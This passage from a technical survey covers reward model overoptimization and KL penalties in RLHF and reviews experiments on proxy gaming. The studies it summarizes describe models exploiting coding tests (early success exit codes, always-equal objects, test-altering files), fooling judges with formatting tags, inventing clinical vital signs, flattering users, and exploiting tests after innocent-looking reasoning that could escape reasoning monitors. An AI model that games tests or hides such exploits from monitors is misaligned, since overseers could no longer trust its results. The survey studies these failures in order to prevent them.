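*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the founding experiment on what happens to true reward. Measuring true reward with human raters would have been too expensive, so the researchers replaced them with a fixed 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO.

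The gold reward rose at first, reached a peak and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted two curves:

best-of-n: gold gain = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = d · (a − b · ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. (The paper calls them α and β, but its β isn't a penalty coefficient.) In the best-of-n curve, the gain a · d grows with the square root of the divergence, while the loss b · d² grows in proportion to the divergence. The net gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that d, or four times the divergence. If best-of-n peaked at 4 nats, for example, its gain would be gone by 16 nats. The reinforcement-learning curve declines more slowly and reaches zero at about 7.4 times the divergence of its peak.

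Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats of divergence. The curve for reinforcement learning is less well supported. Its slope is infinite at zero, so it can't be right for very small divergences.

The gold score peaked higher with larger proxies, and the fitted constants changed smoothly with proxy size. For reinforcement learning, the same value of *a* fitted every proxy size, and only *b* changed, shrinking as proxies grew. With fewer than about 2,000 training comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance at predicting the gold model's choices.

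Using a larger, more capable base model had surprisingly little effect on exploitation of the proxy in this experiment, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than the smaller one and gained less from optimization, but gold reward peaked at nearly the same divergence for both. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same.

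### A penalty that worked like early stopping

Most of the reinforcement-learning runs had no KL penalty, but Gao and colleagues also ran a set with different penalties, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given divergence, the gold reward was the same whatever the penalty. A stronger penalty made the gold reward level off earlier on the same curve, an effect "akin to early stopping".

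At a given divergence, policies trained with a penalty had a higher proxy reward than those trained without one, but their gold reward was not measurably higher. One would expect this if the extra proxy reward came from errors in the proxy. In this setup, the penalty controlled how much optimization took place but did not favor honest improvement over gaming.

Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to training settings. PPO also limits how far each update can move the policy from a recent version of itself. This slows the drift from the base model even without an explicit penalty, so the unpenalized policy in the comparison was still partly restrained.

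"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" cautions against using KL divergence to compare different methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, and also more to reach the point of overoptimization. Some changes to a policy, such as a new habit of phrasing that doesn't affect the reward, add divergence without affecting quality, while a small, well-aimed change can have a large effect. A developer therefore can't use a safe divergence budget for best-of-n to set one for reinforcement learning. Plots of gold reward against proxy reward looked much more alike for the two methods, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward.

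The experiment measured only the difference between the proxy and the gold model. Raters' judgments also differ from what people actually want, and this design can't measure that difference. The policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and Gao and colleagues expect that their curves might not hold for policies that can.

Their reinforcement-learning curve suggests one way to delay the decline, which is to collect fresh comparisons and train a new proxy at intervals. If training has k equal rounds, each covering a distance of d/k, adding up the gains gives

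d · (a − b · ln d + b · ln k)

Four rounds would thus add 1.39 · b · d to the gold reward. This calculation assumes that the constants stay the same from round to round and that the distances d add up. The experiment tested neither assumption. The calculation also can't hold for arbitrarily many rounds, because the fitted curve fails at short distances.

### How much data a budget needs

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of comparison data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one, in which the gain in true reward grows as √min(ln M, K) for M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats.

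Their model is a large pool of possible responses whose true rewards are independent draws from a bell curve. Each prompt makes a fraction p of the pool relevant. M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses, so on average no more than 2pM of the relevant ones appear in the data. A policy knows nothing about the others, and choosing one of them is no better than choosing at random. Even a policy that always found the best response in the data would gain only as much as the maximum of about 2pM draws from a bell curve. Combining this with the square-root law gives

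gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Aouad and colleagues also describe a dataset and a policy that come close to this limit. The dataset contains every pair from a group of √(2M) responses, which is enough to rank the whole group. The policy picks the best relevant response that its budget allows. When the budget and the dataset are large, its gain is within a factor of √2 of the limit. Noisy comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry model give the same kind of growth.

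The formula implies that the budget should grow in proportion to ln(pM). A policy with a smaller budget leaves some of the information in the data unused, while one with a larger budget risks optimizing errors. If p is 1%, the data term is 7.6 nats for 100,000 comparisons and 9.9 nats for a million, so ten times as much data justifies only 2.3 more nats and raises the limit on the gain by 14%. Nobody can measure p directly for a real language model, so the rule describes how a budget should change as data accumulate but gives no starting value.

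Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They used a 4-billion-parameter model to sample 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, formed 300,000 comparisons, and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of them. For each proxy, they applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward at any n.

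For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve based on √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. The √ln M curve also fit the larger proxies well, explaining 98.9% and 97.2% of the variation. It still fit well when the researchers replaced best-of-n with a direct approximation of the optimal policy, made by reweighting the sampled answers by exp(r/β). Randomly changing a third of the labels weakened the fit only slightly.

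The evidence for a logarithm is much stronger than the evidence for its square root. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on ln M explained 99.0% of the variation, almost as much as one based on √ln M, and with noisy labels it fit marginally better. The two are hard to distinguish because ln M only doubled, from 6.4 to 12.6, while M grew 500-fold. With clean labels, the square root fit significantly better for the larger proxies.

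The fits cover the height of the peak but not the divergence at which it occurred, so they only indirectly support the rule for setting a budget. Aouad and colleagues have yet to test the formula with human preferences or with policies trained by reinforcement learning. Their theoretical limit also levels off where Gao and colleagues' curves turn down, because the theory allows for the best possible use of the comparisons, including a proxy that gives unfamiliar responses an average score. A trained reward model may instead give them high scores, in which case exceeding the budget can reduce true reward.

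*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a more drastic result in a related model. A sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy does worse than one that ignores it, unless the proxy conveys an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. But for any given amount of information, maximizing some proxy that conveys that much is still better than ignoring it if the agent's capability, measured as divergence from an uninformed policy, is limited enough.

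### Noise alone doesn't cause a decline

It isn't obvious why true reward should ever fall as proxy reward rises. Write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the proxy's error. If V and X are independent and both follow bell curves, the optimal policy's gain in true reward is

ρ · σ · √(2K)

where σ is the standard deviation of V and ρ is the correlation between V and U over the base model's outputs. With a correlation of 0.7, the policy gets 70% of the gain that a perfect reward would give at the same divergence. That share stays the same however large K becomes, so true reward never declines.

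Gao and colleagues made essentially the same calculation and concluded that something besides simple noise must explain their peaks. They suspect that optimization mostly moved the policy toward answers unlike those the proxy had learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where extra length improves the answer.

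### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the outcome also depends on how often the proxy makes extremely large errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t, and light-tailed otherwise. Bell curves are light-tailed, while power laws, which describe large financial gains and losses fairly well, are heavy-tailed.

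Suppose the base model's error exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for any t of at least 1. The average error is then 1.5, and the average among errors above t is 1.5t. A policy can produce errors above a high threshold t in a fraction 10/t of its outputs, which adds about 15 to the average proxy reward however high t is. The earlier formula for following a strategy part of the time gives the divergence required.

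| Threshold t | Probability of exceeding t under the base model | Share of the policy's outputs above t | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | 0.0003 |

If the error had the same standard deviation but followed a bell curve, adding 15 to the average would take at least 150 nats.

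The KL divergence from the base model is roughly the share of extreme outputs times the logarithm of how much more frequent they have become. If t is the minimum proxy reward of these outputs, their share falls in proportion to 1/t. Under a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t increases. Kwa and colleagues prove that, for any heavy-tailed reward, a policy can exceed any chosen average proxy reward while staying within any chosen KL divergence, however small.

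If the true reward is light-tailed, such a policy hardly improves it, because a tiny divergence can only slightly change the average of a light-tailed quantity. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Z is also infinite at every β, so the training objective has no maximum and the formula for the optimal policy doesn't apply.

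The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. The policies in the table depend on outputs that the base model produces once in a million samples or much less often, and the ones with the smallest divergence depend on the rarest outputs. Kwa and colleagues think that optimizing the usual objective is more likely to increase both the reward and the divergence, so true reward might still improve. They are more pessimistic about a fixed KL budget, which limits the gain in true reward but lets the proxy reward keep rising if the extreme errors grow. A policy could then raise its proxy reward by giving ordinary answers most of the time and using the divergence this frees up to produce outputs with larger errors.

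Selecting outputs by proxy score has the same weakness. If the proxy's error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, outputs above a very high proxy threshold are, on average, no better than the base model's. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), power-law errors with a heavier tail than the true reward can even make proxy and true reward negatively correlated among the top-scoring cases.

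Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, describe what this means for best-of-n and propose a different divergence as a remedy. In their analysis, the reward of the selected output can grow as fast as (ln n)^(1/θ), where θ is 2 for a bell curve and below 1 for heavy tails. Going from 10 samples to 1,000 multiplies this quantity by 1.7 for a bell curve, but by 9 if θ is one half. When the heavy tail comes from the proxy's errors, most of the growth in reward is also error.

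A bounded reward rules out the heavy-tailed case. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an exploit that appears in 1% of outputs can't raise the average by more than 0.01, so a large gain requires frequent exploitation and therefore a substantial divergence. Automatic pass/fail tests have bounded rewards. So does any model with a limited output length, because a finite set of outputs has a highest reward, but that bound may be too high to help in practice. Bounding a reward can also introduce errors. Kwa and colleagues point out that a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to pursue the largest gains or avoid the largest losses.

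### Light tails and the independence assumption

Kwa and colleagues also prove that the optimal policy's average true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero, provided the true reward and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit.

The optimal policy multiplies the base model's probability of each output by exp((V + X)/β), where V is the true reward and X is the proxy's error, and then divides by a normalizing constant Z. The multiplier equals exp(V/β) · exp(X/β), so if V and X are independent under the base model, the error doesn't affect the distribution of V. The policy therefore reaches the same true reward as it would with a perfect proxy at the same β, and the error only adds to the divergence. This requires Z to stay finite as β falls, so the tails must be thinner than an exponential distribution's.

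Independence is a strong assumption. It means that knowing an answer's quality doesn't help you predict how badly the proxy misjudges it. Kwa and colleagues say this seems to fail in practice. Flattery, padding and memorized test answers all violate it, since they score high despite low quality.

Weaker assumptions that sound sufficient aren't. Suppose that true reward follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exact for unusually good and unusually bad outputs, but for those within one standard deviation of the average it has a random error with a standard deviation of 2. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. Yet very high proxy scores come almost entirely from middling outputs that the proxy overrates, so selecting for them can't raise the average true reward above 1. (Kwa and colleagues, who constructed the example, give the limit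 as 0, but it works out as 1. Among the middling outputs, the better ones need less error to reach a high score.)

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that selecting for high proxy reward can keep raising true reward even when the error depends on true reward. This holds if the two are jointly normal and true reward varies more than the error. The paper also gives an example with heavy-tailed errors in which the worst outputs have the largest errors, so selection drives true reward to its minimum. Making the error's tail lighter in that example speeds up the decline, so tail weight alone doesn't determine how bad the outcome is.

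Weakening the penalty magnifies any errors, because the factor exp(X/β) grows more extreme as β falls. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that averaging n separately trained reward models reduces the resulting loss at a rate of 1/√n. Their proof assumes that the models' errors cancel out on average, so it does not cover flaws that all the models share.

### Testing the tails of real reward models

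Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the rewards from two public reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. Starling's rewards for the Llama texts were close to a bell curve, as were the Pythia-based model's rewards for random tokens. Starling's rewards for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail. Light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them.

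Ordinary sampling can't reveal what happens far out in a tail, so the researchers also searched for adversarial strings with an algorithm that repeatedly changes tokens to raise the reward. The best string it found had a reward of 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's own texts. But the string's log-probability under Llama was about −1,340 over 133 tokens. That is 10 nats per token, which makes the string nearly as improbable as tokens drawn at random from Llama's vocabulary.

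A policy that used this string 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and gain almost no reward. The paper reports the gain as 0.02571, but its factors, 0.01 · (2.2377 − 0.3329), multiply to 0.019. A policy with the same divergence could instead give only the best one in 630,000 of Llama's ordinary answers.

Always writing the string would incur a penalty of 26.8 units of reward at β = 0.02. At β = 0.001, the penalty would be only 1.34, leaving a net value of 0.90. That is better than Llama's average answer, but any reasonably common answer with a reward above 0.9 would do better. The KL penalty is therefore effective against exploits in which a string of near-random tokens happens to score well.

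The search covered only a small part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, so it can't rule out stronger exploits. Kwa and colleagues also had to explain why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall even though reward models appear to be light-tailed. They favor the explanation that error and quality are dependent, because outputs whose proxy reward is too high tend to have features that lower their true reward. They also say that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors, or that a better search might find heavy tails in the public ones.

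If dependence is the explanation, the errors that matter most can occur in fluent text that the base model already writes fairly often. In the earlier example, always flattering the user took 1.2 nats of divergence, about a thousandth of the amount needed to always write the adversarial string.

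## What changes when the penalty, the reference model or the prompt changes

Developers can try to discourage gaming by raising β, changing the reference model or the prompt, or measuring divergence differently. Such a change helps only if it discourages gaming more than it discourages honest improvement.

### Raising β

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute trained models on programming problems whose tests had three deliberate weaknesses. A program could exit early with a code that signals success, return an object that compares as equal to everything, or add a file that changes how the tests run. Passing the tests earned 4 units of reward and correct formatting earned 1. In one setting, the prompt described the exploits and included an instruction not to use them.

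The researchers trained Olmo models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion at β = 0, 0.005 and 0.02. All four learned to exploit the tests at most of these values. For the larger Olmo model, they also tried β = 0.1 and several ways of describing the exploits. Lower β led to exploits sooner and more consistently.

The penalty formula predicts that penalties this small can't outweigh the exploits' extra reward. At β = 0.02, a reward gap of 4 offsets a divergence of 200 nats. The training algorithm, a variant of GRPO, also rescales rewards within each group of samples, which could lower this to about 100 nats. Even at β = 0.1, the rescaled gap would offset about 20 nats, enough for an exploit with a base rate of two in a billion. The real exploits were probably far more common, because the reference model was given the same prompt, which described them.

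### Ordinary reasoning followed by an exploit

With the higher penalty, the models more often tried to solve the problem in their reasoning and then exploited the tests anyway, although the prompt required their reasoning to match their output. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the exploit rate was similar at β = 0 and β = 0.02, but this mismatch was much more common at 0.02. Golechha and colleagues do not claim that the penalty causes it, because they compared very few runs and did not repeat them with more random seeds. The 32-billion-parameter model also exploited tests without mentioning it in a pipeline with β = 0, so a penalty can't be the only cause.

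The divergence formula suggests an explanation, which the study did not test. The divergence of an output is the divergence of its reasoning plus the divergence of its code given that reasoning. Suppose the reference model nearly always reasons about the problem in the ordinary way, and then exploits the tests once in 10,000 attempts. Once in 100,000 attempts it reasons openly about cheating, and then it cheats half the time. A policy that always adds an exploit to ordinary reasoning diverges by 9.2 nats, while one that always reasons openly about cheating and then cheats diverges by 12.2. In the first case, the policy can leave thousands of tokens of reasoning unchanged and diverge only at the few tokens that carry out the exploit.

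If both routes earned the same reward, the optimal policy would take the silent route 20 times as often as the open one at any positive β. But open reasoning may produce a working exploit more reliably. If it raised the average reward by 0.03 units, the two routes would be equally likely at β = 0.01, and the silent route would be more likely only at a higher β.

These base rates are invented, and real ones could support the opposite conclusion. A prompt that describes the exploits may make a model quite likely to discuss them. Researchers could check the rates by sampling from the reference model. EleutherAI's finding that most early exploits followed innocent-looking reasoning fits the explanation. If the explanation is right, a penalty meant to keep outputs natural could make gaming harder to detect by monitoring a model's reasoning.

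### A penalty that stopped gaming and learning

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained Qwen3-4B on the coding benchmark discussed earlier, in which a program can supply its own tests. They compared training with no penalty, with an ordinary KL penalty at β = 0.05, and with a penalty of the same weight that measures divergence under a different prompt from the training prompt. The table gives averages over four evaluation prompts.

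| Training | Correct solutions | Exploits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 0% |
| No penalty | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| Ordinary KL penalty | 40.3% | 0% |
| Penalty under the default prompt | 44.2% | under 0.1% |

The ordinary penalty removed the exploits along with most of the improvement. The effect on exploits is clear, but the effect on accuracy is less certain because a gain of 4.5 percentage points is only about seven of the 150 test problems, and three runs of the same method could differ by several points.

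In this case gaming required more divergence than honest improvement. Without a penalty, accuracy under the training prompt rose from 38.0% to 45.4%, which would take only 0.011 nats of divergence if the pass rate were the same on every problem. Raising the exploit rate from the 0.09% measured earlier on this benchmark to 49.8% takes at least 2.8 nats. Honest improvement would take more divergence than estimated here if the gains came from problems that the model had almost never solved.

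But both amounts are too small to explain the result. At β = 0.05, the penalties are less than 0.001 and about 0.14 units of reward, while passing earned 3 units. Even a policy that always used the exploit would lose only 0.35 units, so the optimal policy would still use it on problems it couldn't solve. The penalty seems instead to have slowed the whole 200-update run, much as early stopping would. Gao and colleagues saw the same pattern in their experiments with reward models.

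### Measuring divergence under another prompt

The variant in the last row of the table kept most of the gain. During training, a system prompt told the model that it was an expert Python programmer. The penalty applied only to what the model wrote without a system prompt, which Zhao and colleagues treat as its default persona. They wanted to preserve this default because they had found that habits learned under a prompt close to it tend to spread to other prompts.

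In principle, a policy can avoid this penalty entirely by exploiting the tests only under the programmer prompt. Something close to this happened when the researchers fine-tuned the model on written examples of exploits. With a similar penalty, the model still exploited tests 74% of the time under its training prompt, but the rate under other prompts fell from about 70% to 11%.

In reinforcement learning, however, exploits almost disappeared under the training prompt too. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages exploits in every context from the start, so the policy seldom samples one that the reward could reinforce. If so, the penalty works by keeping the policy from discovering the exploit, and a longer run might still find it. Penalty weights from 0.01 to 1 all kept the exploit rate at or below 0.7% under the four ordinary prompts, and raising the weight within that range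 mainly reduced accuracy. At the lowest weight, the rate was 7.6% when a prompt described the loophole and encouraged its use.

### Making exploits more likely before training

Before reinforcement learning begins, a developer can also change how likely the model is to game. Golechha and colleagues deliberately raised that likelihood by training their four models on about 70,000 synthetic articles, blog posts and papers that described the three exploits. When asked general questions about reward hacking, the trained models named one of these exploits 25–30% of the time, compared with 0–7% for the original models.

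The trained models rarely acted on this knowledge. On coding tasks with no hints, they exploited the tests at a very low rate, while the original models never did. When the prompt described the exploits, the documents generally did not change the rate for the Olmo models but raised it for the GPT-OSS models.

Reinforcement learning without hints reversed this contrast. Both Olmo models learned to exploit the tests in both of their runs, and neither GPT-OSS model did. When a misconfiguration added the prompt describing the exploits, all four models learned to exploit the tests. The documents and the prompt probably made the policy more likely to sample an exploit. They can't have worked by lowering a KL penalty, because these runs had none. But familiarity with an exploit was not enough for the GPT-OSS models, which had already been through OpenAI's full training, whereas the Olmo models started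 from pretrained checkpoints.

The wording of a prompt has a similar effect. Golechha and colleagues trained the smaller Olmo model at β = 0.02 with six versions of the system prompt. It learned to exploit the tests with all six, soonest when asked to and latest when told not to. Wording that encourages cheating also raises the exploit's probability under the reference model, so the KL penalty for the exploit falls.

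Some researchers permit exploits during training, hoping that the model will learn to use them only when permitted. This technique, called inoculation prompting, worked poorly in experiments by Zhao and colleagues. Models trained with a prompt that described and allowed the loophole still used it in 23% to 45% of their answers under four ordinary prompts, and their average accuracy was no higher than before training.

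### Resetting the reference model

Some developers, including R1-Zero's, periodically replace the reference model with the current policy, which resets the penalty to zero. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show what this does to the optimum. If each round reaches its optimal policy, that policy becomes the next round's π0, and the exponential factors multiply. After k rounds,

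π(x) ∝ π0(x) · exp(k · r(x)/β)

This is the optimal policy for a single round with a coefficient of β/k. Take the earlier task, which the base model solves honestly 2% of the time for a reward of 0.8 and games 0.1% of the time for a reward of 1. With β fixed at 0.2, resetting the reference after each round gives:

| Round | Equivalent β | Honest | Gaming | Nats needed to always game, from that round's reference |
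|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 49.2% | 6.7% | 6.9 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 72.2% | 26.7% | 2.7 |
| 3 | 0.067 | 50% | 50% | 1.3 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 26.8% | 73.2% | 0.7 |

Resetting the reference model can move a policy past the break-even point without any change in the settings, so a developer who looked only at β would see no difference.

Resets did better in practice than this analysis suggests. Ackermann and colleagues trained four models to summarize Reddit posts, using a large reward model as the measure of true quality. For three of the models, resets raised the share of summaries that beat a reference summary from 62.2% to 78.1%, from 68.5% to 76.4% and from 54.1% to 70.2%. The fourth barely changed (82.5% to 82.0%). No fixed β matched the results with resets. Lowering β on a schedule that gave the same optimum after each round closed only part of the gap.

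The optimum therefore can't explain the advantage of resets. Runs with and without resets reached similar proxy rewards at the point where they should match in theory, but the true reward was higher with resets. The researchers attribute this to training each round well past the point where the reward levels off. The policy then settled where small changes to its parameters barely changed the reward, and the proxy scored its outputs more accurately. These results come from one kind of reward model on one task. An exploit that remains advantageous would still become more likely in every round.

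### Penalizing sharp peaks in the reward

Ackermann and colleagues then tried to produce the same effect directly with gradient regularization, which has no reference model. It subtracts a penalty proportional to ‖∇J‖², the squared length of the gradient of the average proxy reward with respect to the policy's parameters. Estimating this term's effect takes one extra gradient calculation after a small trial step.

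The idea is that exploits are often narrow peaks in the proxy reward. Adding odd brackets to a wrong answer, for example, may greatly change a judge's score but hardly change the answer's quality. Suppose the true rewards of two outputs can differ by at most L times the distance between them. If the proxy rewards of two very similar outputs differ by much more than that, at least one of those proxy rewards must be wrong. A flat enough peak provably limits how often such pairs occur, although the proof assumes continuous actions rather than words.

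They tested the method on school mathematics problems, with either an exact check of the answer or a small language model as the judge. The table shows accuracy on new problems.

| Reward | Policy size (billions of parameters) | Before training | No regularization | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact check | 0.5 | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Exact check | 1.5 | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
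| Judge | 0.5 | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge | 1.5 | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Without regularization, the larger policy ended up far worse than it had started. Policies wrote excessive brackets and invented new formatting tags to fool the judge. A base model rarely writes such text, so a KL penalty works well against this kind of exploit, and here it prevented the collapse. With an exact check, there was much less to exploit, and the penalty lowered the smaller policy's accuracy by about eight points.

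Gradient regularization did best in every row, but the researchers had not tuned β for these experiments. They did tune each method in a separate test on general instructions, where a 3-billion-parameter model beat reference answers 59.2% of the time with gradient regularization, 52.8% with a KL penalty, 49.2% with resets and 44.2% with neither. GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the training preferences and judged the results, so the test can't reveal GPT-4.1 Nano's own biases.

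Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method may favor an exploit if the false peak is broad, though they did not encounter such a case. Sycophancy might be an example, since a judge that rewards agreement will probably reward it almost however it is worded.

### Using the probability ratio instead of its logarithm

Chi-squared (χ²) divergence averages the probability ratio over the policy's outputs, where KL divergence averages its logarithm, and then subtracts 1:

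χ²(π‖π0) = E[π(x)/π0(x)] − 1

If the base model follows a strategy with probability p, a policy that always follows it has a χ² divergence of at least 1/p − 1 and a KL divergence of at least −ln p nats. To compare the penalties, we can choose the χ² coefficient so that always following a strategy with a 2% base rate incurs the same minimum penalty as under KL at β = 0.1.

| Base rate | KL divergence | χ² divergence | KL penalty | χ² penalty |
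|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2 | 2.3 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 2% | 3.9 | 49 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 999 | 0.69 | 8.0 |
| 1 in a million | 13.8 | 999,999 | 1.4 | about 8,000 |

The χ² penalty almost rules out very rare strategies, but it penalizes common ones less than KL does. A model that already flatters users 30% of the time could flatter them always and incur a sixth of the KL penalty. Honest strategies are not exempt. If the base model writes a correct proof once in a million attempts, the χ² penalty would be just as prohibitive for that proof as for an exploit with the same base rate.

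Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) favor χ² divergence in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* because it measures how well the training data cover a policy's outputs. If a reward model has a root-mean-square error of ε on the base model's outputs, its average error on the policy's outputs is at most ε · √(1 + χ²). For a policy that always follows a strategy the base model follows 2% of the time, the bound is 7.1ε. KL divergence gives no such bound, as the earlier example of heavy-tailed errors showed. The errors in that example had a variance of 0.75, so raising their average by 15 would take a χ² divergence of at least 300.

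Their method changes one line of DPO so that training compares ratios as well as log-ratios. They prove that the number of human comparisons needed to match a given policy depends on how well the data cover that policy. For methods without pessimism, the number generally depends on the worst-covered policy that training might choose. The guarantee covers errors from having too little data, but it treats the raters' preferences as the truth, so it doesn't protect against a bias the raters share.

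### Counting the situations an agent visits

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) applies χ² to an agent's situations as well as its actions. It compares how much of their time the policy and the base model spend in each combination of the two. A bound links this quantity to true reward. Let ρ be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over the situations and actions of the base model, and measure each gain in standard deviations. Then

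true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)) / ρ

The proxy reward is the sum of a part proportional to the true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with it. A policy with a given χ² divergence can raise the average of the remainder by at most √χ² of its standard deviations, so the rest of the proxy gain must come from true reward. With ρ = 0.7 and a χ² divergence of 4, a proxy gain of 2 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.82, but for a proxy gain of 1 the bound is negative and does not guarantee any true gain.

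This measure penalizes an agent for remaining in an unusual situation. As episodes grow longer, the KL divergence per step of a repetitive pattern shrinks, but the share of time spent in the pattern doesn't. If the penalty is based on this share and the reward is averaged over steps, longer episodes don't dilute the penalty. Situations are hard to define for language models. If a situation includes all the preceding text, almost none recur, so developers would need a coarser description, like the conversation summaries suggested earlier.

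In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) train a reward model to discard information irrelevant to preferences. They then penalize answers whose representations in the reward model are far from those of the reference model's answers. An ordinary answer in unusual words can avoid this penalty even though its tokens diverge. Across four language models and 15 datasets, they found that the representations of gamed answers were outliers. Habits that the reference model already has, such as frequent agreement, presumably would not stand out this way.

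### Tempering the base model

Another option is to raise the base model's probabilities to a power α before applying the reward, as Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, propose. With our β, the optimal policy becomes

π(x) ∝ π0(x)^α · exp(r(x)/β)

This is the same as adding β · (α − 1) · ln π0(x) to the reward. Unlike the KL penalty, the extra term penalizes an output when α is above 1 for being improbable under the base model, even if the policy produces it no more often than before. Long answers would be penalized heavily because their log-probabilities sum over more tokens, so for mathematics the researchers averaged the log-probability over an answer's tokens.

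Tempering also changes the balance between strategies with equal total probability. Suppose the base model follows each of two strategies once in 1,000 attempts. The first always uses the same wording, while the second has 1,000 equally likely wordings. The KL penalty is the same for both, but tempering with α = 2 gives the first 1,000 times as much weight as the second. Tempering could therefore favor a hack if it is boilerplate and honest solutions vary.

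Wang and colleagues used the formula to choose among a model's possible answers without training it further. For multiple-choice science questions, they chose α and β using 200 questions with known answers. A 7-billion-parameter model got 63.4% right on its own. Combining the model with an artificial reward of varying accuracy usually worked better than using either alone. As the reward became less reliable, accuracy fell toward the model's own level, while following only the reward would have made accuracy much lower. When the reward was right less than about 40% of the time, it worked best to prefer answers the reward scored low. The benefit depended on having known answers for calibration, so the method can't identify a misleading reward from probabilities alone.

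### Correcting the judge where the policy will go

Envelope sampling selects which outputs experts should check before training and leaves the penalty unchanged. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, note that checking the base model's ordinary outputs can miss rare ones that a judge overrates and that training will amplify. They first work out, or train, the policy that is optimal for the uncorrected judge, then sample from it, keeping rare outputs more readily than common ones. Experts label this sample, and developers use the labels to correct the judge. After this correction, an exploit may still require as little divergence as before, but it no longer earns the extra reward.

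In one experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded complete documentation, so inventing vital signs could raise a note's score. Another model rewrote the judge's instructions using eight labeled notes. Before training, 1.6% of notes contained three or more invented vital signs. After training, the share was 19.8% when the eight notes came from the base model and 1.0% when they came from envelope sampling. A stronger language model labeled the notes, although physicians would ideally have done so.

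The second experiment tested sycophancy by having a 27-billion-parameter model choose between the correct answer to a trivia question and the wrong answer its user believed. The model chose the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. Optimizing for a judge that favored agreement, at β = 0.25, would raise this error rate to 37.7%. After 256 answers from the base model were labeled, the rate stayed above 33%, because nearly all of those answers were correct. The same number of labels from envelope sampling reduced it to 2.1%.

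The theory behind Dandapanthula and colleagues' method assumes that the judge is already fairly accurate. Like the direct penalty on agreement, the method needs someone who can recognize a bad answer. Its main advantage is that this person has fewer answers to check.

### Which recipes still use the penalty

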